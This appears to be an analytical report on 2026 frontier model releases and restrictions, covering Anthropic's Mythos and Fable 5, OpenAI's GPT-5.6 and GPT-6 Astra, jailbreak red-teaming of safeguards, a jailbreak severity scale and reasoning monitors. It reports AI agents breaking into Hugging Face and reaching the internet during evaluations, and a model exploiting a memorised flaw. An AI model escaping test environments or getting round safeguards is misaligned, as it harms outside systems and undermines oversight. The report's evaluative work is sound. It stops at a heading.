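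Observers disagreed about what the footnote meant. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a commenter objected to the reading that the policy had failed to control the release, and suggested more charitably that the model posed a specific threat of a kind the policy was never meant to handle. That is probably what Anthropic meant, but it is a weak defence of the policy. Anthropic had just rewritten the policy, yet it did not contribute to the company's first decision to withhold a finished model because of a dangerous ability.

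Under OpenAI's framework, which does cover cybersecurity, a model with these abilities would probably have counted as High. OpenAI would then have had to make and defend a formal judgement about its safeguards, but it would not have had to withhold the model.

Anthropic had complete discretion over the restriction, including when to end it. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for a model of this class, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards may have been ready by then, but Anthropic had not said beforehand what test they would have to pass, so outsiders had no prior commitment to compare the result with.

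The next company to build such a model could sell it and truthfully say it had complied with a policy like Anthropic's. Anthropic's example would put some pressure on that company, since customers and officials now know that a company can withhold its best model and stay in business. But a company that was short of money or a few weeks behind a rival might easily resist that pressure. Adding a cyber threshold to the policy would not have changed the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, but it would make releasing a similar model harder to justify next time.

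Anthropic may have broken the one duty that the policy did impose here. Version 3.0 required the company to publish an account of how a significantly more capable model changed its assessment of risk. The account was due when Anthropic deployed the model publicly, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published it on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began and weeks after the launch partners got access. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that giving the partners access was already a public deployment, so the account was probably late. It describes the case under the 30-day deadline as less clear.

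Either point is hard to settle because the policy did not define "public" deployment or "significant" risk, and the 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model qualified. A few weeks' delay probably did little harm. The vague wording is a bigger problem because nobody outside the company can tell whether it followed the policy.

### What the system card concedes

Mythos Preview was difficult to measure because it had reached the top of many objective tests. This shows most clearly in the rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied on a set of research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed them presumably could not speed up AI research very much. Mythos Preview did so well that Anthropic could no longer use the tasks for this purpose.

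Anthropic then asked 18 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

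Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and checked whether its models were improving faster than before. The rate of improvement had increased by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts divided the earlier period from the later one. Doubling the pace of progress would cross the policy's threshold if AI had caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the recent advances and concluded that the advances were due to human researchers. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support publicly, because the details were commercially or scientifically sensitive.

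The rating was based mainly on the judgement of one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched them work, and thought the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. People who use a model every day know things that no benchmark can measure, and the judgement may well have been correct, but outsiders have no way to repeat it.

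Besides affecting its capability tests, the oversights that Anthropic discovered late had put the company at risk of trusting too much in monitoring its models' written reasoning. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text in some tests, although they could handle a million. Repeating the tests on Opus 4.6 did not change its conclusions. The company said it was not confident it had found every problem.

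A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left out most of these admissions. Still, they weaken the low-risk ratings far more than they weaken the decision to withhold the model, because the ratings depend on what the model failed to do in tests, while the decision rested on exploits it had written.

### What outsiders could check

The most independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that designed and ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of data. Until April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

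UK AISI also built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours and 32 steps to take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to take it over completely, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the same network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten.

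Software maintainers could confirm particular flaws, but in April very few could do so publicly, because more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found had not been fixed and describing them would have helped attackers. For some, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints of a document. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged, a hash proves only that a file exists, and the file could be empty.

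*Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), which Anthropic published on 22 May, reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws in open-source software that the model rated as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples may not be comparable, but the larger one suggests that the April figure overstated how accurately the model rates severity. Even at the 62.4% rate, the full 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

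Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had been fixed by 22 May. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought its count missed some fixes, but maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. The slow pace of repairs was a serious weakness in the plan, because restricting the model helps defenders only to the extent that they can fix software before attackers get a similar model.

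The partners gave mostly favourable accounts. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies know their own code, but Anthropic chose them and was paying for their usage. But in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the AI tools the project already used.

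Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of this disagreement by treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly about exploits, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. It could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations disclosed more than three times as many serious flaws as their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also led to much more spending on finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

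Even this analysis relied partly on Anthropic. Epoch AI attributed much of the jump to four tests, and Anthropic had run its own models on three of them. One of the three, ExploitBench, was created by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd and uses 41 repaired flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of them, and no other model managed even one under the same conditions. The researchers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts, so serious error or exaggeration is unlikely. The fourth test, UK AISI's simulations, also showed a clear lead.

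Outsiders could not check the rest of Anthropic's account, including the internal incidents and the research behind the faster progress. Anthropic removed some passages from its public report on the risk of misbehaviour but let technical staff and some outside reviewers see them. Above all, nobody outside the company could see how it reached its decision or whether its stated reasons were the ones that mattered most.

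### Publicity or computing power

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, much as others had accused OpenAI over GPT-2. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a number of cyber benchmarks and had launched without disaster. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the version that partners received was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. The lack of a disaster in the few weeks after the weaker model's launch is therefore little evidence of what would have followed a general release of Mythos Preview.

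The evidence is good enough to reject the charge that Anthropic invented or greatly inflated the danger, at least for exploits. Anthropic had measurements, a government body got similar results in its own tests, and maintainers were fixing real flaws. By contrast, OpenAI offered writing samples and a hunch about misuse in February 2019.

Anthropic may also have wanted the publicity, since a warning can be both true and excellent advertising. Through the warning, Anthropic told potential customers that it had the most capable model in the world. It also gave access to some of the largest technology companies, which would later pay for the model. The cost was limited, because although Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, it was selling Fable 5 nine weeks later. These facts make the decision easier to explain commercially, but they don't show that Anthropic would have released the model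 with the same test results if nobody had been watching.

The other suspicion was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors this was the real reason for withholding the model. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so it was hardly a neutral judge, but US officials had similar doubts. When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access, the White House objected, partly on security grounds. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report, officials including AI adviser David Sacks believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its rivals and that new supply deals would take time to help. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted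 in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

A chip shortage would explain a small release and a gradual expansion, but it explains the rest of the arrangement less well. A company that only lacked chips could have raised the price and sold the model for any purpose, whereas Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of usage and allowed only security work. It also tried to add customers when the government wanted it to wait. Nine weeks would have been long enough either to build better safeguards or to bring more computers into service, so the date of the next release doesn't favor either explanation.

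Limited capacity may have made it easier for Anthropic to hold the model back, since it would have lost fewer sales. Establishing how much this mattered would require internal records. The cyber findings were a sufficient reason for the restriction on their own, and they are the only part of the explanation that outsiders have been able to test.

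## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: restricted by the US government

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models that their developers considered safe to release. Three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to it. It also asked OpenAI, before the launch of GPT-5.6, to limit that model. Both companies had told officials about their models in advance and tested their safeguards at length.

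### What Anthropic reported before the launch

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

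Fable 5's underlying model was about as good at attacking software as Mythos Preview. With the safeguards off, it wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88%) at the Firefox test, compared with about 9% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was therefore safe at its launch on 9 June only if Anthropic's safeguards worked.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at the launch that it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch attackers before they did much damage, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help.

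The details in the system card are less reassuring. In a public contest, outsiders attacked Opus 4.8 with protections similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equated to roughly 1,000 hours of work, and got past the safeguards on only two tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants could not heavily automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might.

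UK AISI briefly tested the final version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers could get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on this when Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic therefore knew on 9 June that skilled people could partly get past its safeguards, and it published this.

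### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company had notified the government several times of the planned release, and officials had not objected. But the two sides had little trust in each other. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

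A newer dispute concerned access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. By the same account, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

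Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy called Bessent the same day and added that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor.

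Accounts of the next day differ, though they could both be true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

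The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order's legal basis was uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers Congress never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those people use over the internet without receiving a copy.

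Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 organisations, including federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

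### The evidence on each side

Officials at first described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally. The fullest public account of Amazon's findings is *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, which had the most to gain from playing them down. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic tried to reproduce these results with weaker models. Those that identified the same flaws included Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model that Anthropic tested on the exploit, at least eight, could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

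This is a good answer to the government's reasoning. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. They probably could have, but in this case they would have gained nothing that a Chinese model could not already give them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

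Still, Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. An attacker might be able to do more with a jailbreak than they did, just as a model might be able to do more than a capability test shows. Officials could reasonably have asked whether the same method would also make Fable 5 find flaws that no other model could. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability. The government lifted the order after more than two weeks of joint work, which suggests that officials found nothing worse, but neither side had had much time to look by 12 June.

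The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a more general argument for the government. Anthropic had itself decided that the model was too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so releasing Fable 5 would create much the same danger if people could easily get past the safeguards. The argument is sound, but Amazon's finding did not show that people could easily reach the dangerous abilities. UK AISI's partial success would have been better evidence for it. Those results were in the system card three days before the order, yet none of the accounts of the decision mentions them.

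A source familiar with the government's thinking made a different complaint to Axios, that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. This is partly unfair, because Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a better classifier in 90 minutes. But it could have paused the model for a few days, and it reportedly resisted requests to do so. Anthropic was probably right that the finding was minor, but it was asking officials who already distrusted it to accept its judgement of a fault in its own new product.

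The government has also said it made its own assessment. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), when a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done this evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

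CAISI's view of the safeguards complicates this defence. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, testers at the department that issued the order thought highly of safeguards the department had treated as inadequate. Anthropic does not say when they reached this view, so it may have been after 12 June. Officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public learned of CAISI's opinion from Anthropic, the company it had evaluated.

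To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the technique Amazon reported. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, its users now get more refusals for very little added safety.

### How to rate a jailbreak

Part of the disagreement came from how Anthropic had set up its classifiers. It had deliberately made them block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a dangerous request would have to look very safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its account, Amazon had got the model to answer requests within the margin, but not the dangerous requests beyond it. An outsider who sees the model answer a request it should refuse can't easily tell which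 kind it was. A wide margin therefore makes a model safer, but it also gives people more ways to get a response that looks like a failure of its safeguards.

At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The ratings run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

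- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* measures how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

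If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Amazon's finding would get that rating because much weaker models could produce the same results. Raters may raise a rating, for instance if the model has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. That example would not apply here, since Anthropic described the flaws as minor and already known.

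The result depends almost entirely on the judgement about capability gain. If an official disagreed and gave the finding one point for it, the other three scores would also count, and they are much harder to settle. Breadth would probably be low, as Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow. Discoverability could be high, because Amazon's researchers found the technique within about two days of the launch. But the draft scores discoverability as zero if a trusted finder keeps the technique confidential, and Amazon apparently did not disclose it to the public. Anthropic had tried to reassure officials by telling them that the jailbreak was relatively simple, but that would tend to raise the score for ease of weaponization.

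That judgement also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for measuring how much harm one jailbreak adds. But if all the public models improve together, an increasing amount of dangerous behaviour will rate as zero, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI avoided a similar problem with ChatGPT agent when it refused to judge the product only by its small improvement over the previous model.

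Anthropic drafted the scale during a dispute over its own model, and the scale supports its side. It is still better than the situation on 12 June, when there was no agreed standard for which jailbreaks justified action. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI company knows how to build. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. That is hard to dispute if the rule applied to every model, but officials told Axios they were concerned only with models at or above the level of Mythos.

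### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards. Its staff will work alongside the government's testers before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials and let them test the repairs. It will also show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.
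- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do: look for security risks and address them, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report any malicious activity. Some of this continued earlier work, as Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years. The new part was Lutnick's statement that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

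The two versions differ on what Anthropic would report. Anthropic offered to tell officials about *significant* jailbreaks and misuse, which leaves it to judge what is significant. Lutnick wrote of *any* malicious activity, which could include many trivial cases for a model with hundreds of millions of potential users. If the government enforces his version, Anthropic will have a reporting duty that no law imposes and that its competitors do not share. The public may also see little of what Anthropic reports.

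### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic shut down Fable 5, and had let the White House preview the model's abilities. In late June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

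A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT‑5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. No jailbreak seems to have prompted the government this time. OpenAI's own figures fit the source's description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text.

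OpenAI also reported that Sol had found flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, along with some of the building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. The company concluded that Sol was below the Critical threshold. To look for universal jailbreaks, it had run automated attacks on the safeguards, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single standard AI chip. OpenAI's framework would have allowed a wide release with adequate safeguards, so the government's request was stricter than the company's own rules.

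The preview began on 26 June with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or types. OpenAI said it sent names to the government and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the government was approving access customer by customer. Neither the list nor the criteria were public, so outsiders could not check whether the choices had anything to do with security.

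CAISI tested GPT-5.6 further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. The delay did some good if those changes improved the safeguards, but Altman's remarks do not show what the changes were.

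### How voluntary the limits were

No law or order obliged OpenAI to hold the model back, and the company described the arrangement as voluntary. In Axios' *Scoop*, a source said that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model widely. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing.

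OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. The request came less than two weeks after Lutnick's order took the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market. Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman on 24 June and, according to Axios' source, wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. An administration official had already said that any model at the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

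OpenAI's explanation suggests that it was responding to this pressure. It wrote that government control of access should not become the long-term default, but that accepting it for now was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI could legally have refused and might have faced no consequences, but "voluntary" poorly describes a request from officials who had just shown what they could do to a company that said no.

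The informality also put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Anthropic had a written order from a named official and could try to challenge the order's legal basis, while OpenAI had only a request, with no published criteria and no way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

### Whether reporting to the government helped

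These two cases are only weak evidence that openness doesn't benefit AI companies. A company that believed this would tell the government as little as possible. Anthropic published its test results and still lost its model, and OpenAI briefed officials early and still had to limit its launch.

Anthropic's report did not prevent the restriction, mainly because it did not address the question officials faced on 12 June, which was whether a jailbreak was trivial or dangerous. The company had predicted that people would find jailbreaks, but it had not agreed with the government beforehand on how to judge their severity. When Amazon reported its finding, officials had to weigh a warning from a technically competent company with little to gain from a shutdown against reassurance from the company selling the model. An agreed severity scale and a tester whom both sides trusted might have changed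 this, though another thousand hours of red-teaming probably would not have.

OpenAI's early briefing may well have reduced the damage. Officials would have learned of the model's abilities by launch day anyway, and a surprise release might have led to an order like the one against Anthropic. Instead, OpenAI had 13 days of restricted access, before most customers had started using the model. Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people had already built into their work, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

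Early notice can't explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had given it too. The government also had a long-running feud with Anthropic and a better relationship with OpenAI. With only two cases, nobody can separate the effect of politics from the effect of each company's behavior.

The standard that officials applied gives companies a stronger reason to keep quiet. Officials compared both models with Mythos, whose abilities the public knew about largely because Anthropic had measured and published them in April. OpenAI then reported that its model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a difficult test of writing exploits. A company that ran fewer such tests, or put less effort into them, would give officials less reason to restrict its model. CAISI could correct for this with its own tests, but under a voluntary scheme it depends on companies to hand over their models before release.

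## GPT-6 Astra: delayed at a company's own danger threshold, then released

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework. It tightened its security and paused some of the work. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model to the public. Astra's dangerous test result was covered by a rule that OpenAI had written for itself years earlier. By contrast, Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, and government officials restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

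### What counts as Critical

OpenAI rates a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a complete and novel attack on hardened targets. A hardened system has added layers of protection, so a single flaw is seldom enough to take it over.

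The definition sets a high bar but leaves "many" and "hardened" undefined, so two honest experts could rate the same results differently.

OpenAI had been treating its best models as High, the level below Critical, since February 2026. A Critical model also needs safeguards during its development, because a criminal could use it to attack a bank or a power grid, or the model could break into a system by itself, even during a test inside the company. By the time OpenAI had to apply this rule to Astra, some of the company's less capable models had already broken into systems by themselves.

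### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from the target. During this evaluation, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most difficult ExploitGym problems as central to the incident.

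Astra was not involved. OpenAI added that its later tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This is only partly reassuring, because testers routinely switch such safeguards off to measure what a model can do. OpenAI has also disclosed separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside organizations. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in its test and disabled the cyber classifiers. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had meant to keep its evaluations offline.

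After the incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks, including some of Astra's own, and used the time to improve the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. The larger runs it held back for longer were meant for future versions of Astra.

On 7 August, after the first results on Astra itself, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It acted on that doubt much as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. Monitors would read the model's reasoning during training and testing, and could call in staff to interrupt anything risky. Work on Astra that already met these requirements could continue.

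OpenAI restarted the largest of the delayed training runs on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first public warning.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI first cited ExploitBench, the test on repaired flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had fully exploited about half of those flaws. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI counted a flaw as fully exploited if any of five attempts succeeded.

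The perfect score was suspicious because the flaws were old enough that they could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, OpenAI gave the model a flaw from 2023 to exploit. Astra failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that one to take control. This still takes skill, but not the skill the test should measure.

OpenAI therefore built a second version with 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, while writing much less text. It also found and used two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, that were not a planned part of the test. Finding them is better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

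Both benchmarks cover one component of one browser. To see what Astra could do against complete products, OpenAI's security experts tested it in a laboratory on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends.

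Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. With the finished exploit, opening a single web file let an attacker run commands on the computer. Astra also attacked the operating system, and took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and did not name the products.

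Outside testers saw a similar jump, though with a limit that matters for the rating. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and it solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
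|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This counts against the Critical rating if its conditions are read literally, because both require hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra defeat two such targets, a browser and an operating system, which is a small number to count as "many".

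A company looking for a reason to rate Astra as High could have found one here, but OpenAI gave more weight to what the model had done in the longest and best-equipped tests. That is the right way to read such evidence, because an exploit that works on the official release of a browser is hard to dispute.

### The evidence for releasing it

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI relied heavily on two comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, one about people who might misuse the model and the other about the model's own conduct.

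To test for misuse, OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. Sol refused 59% of them and Astra 91.5%. Astra clearly improved, but the test favoured it. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts and told them to jailbreak its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model not used in Astra's training.

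The remaining 8.5% also matters because an attacker can try again. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though. The test also left out the public product's classifiers, so it measured only the first layer of protection, while the safety of the release depended on how the layers worked together.

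The evidence on the complete system is more useful, though OpenAI published fewer numbers for it. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. Four private organisations, which OpenAI did not name, also attacked the safeguards. They could see which layer had blocked each request, which gave them more information than an ordinary user has. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, which required a technique to get past the rules and leave the model capable enough to be useful.

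OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. They had the advantage of seeing the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks they found, but their success suggests that more exist, and that the four outside groups may have failed for lack of time or information. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist and aims to make them hard to find.

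### The trap tests

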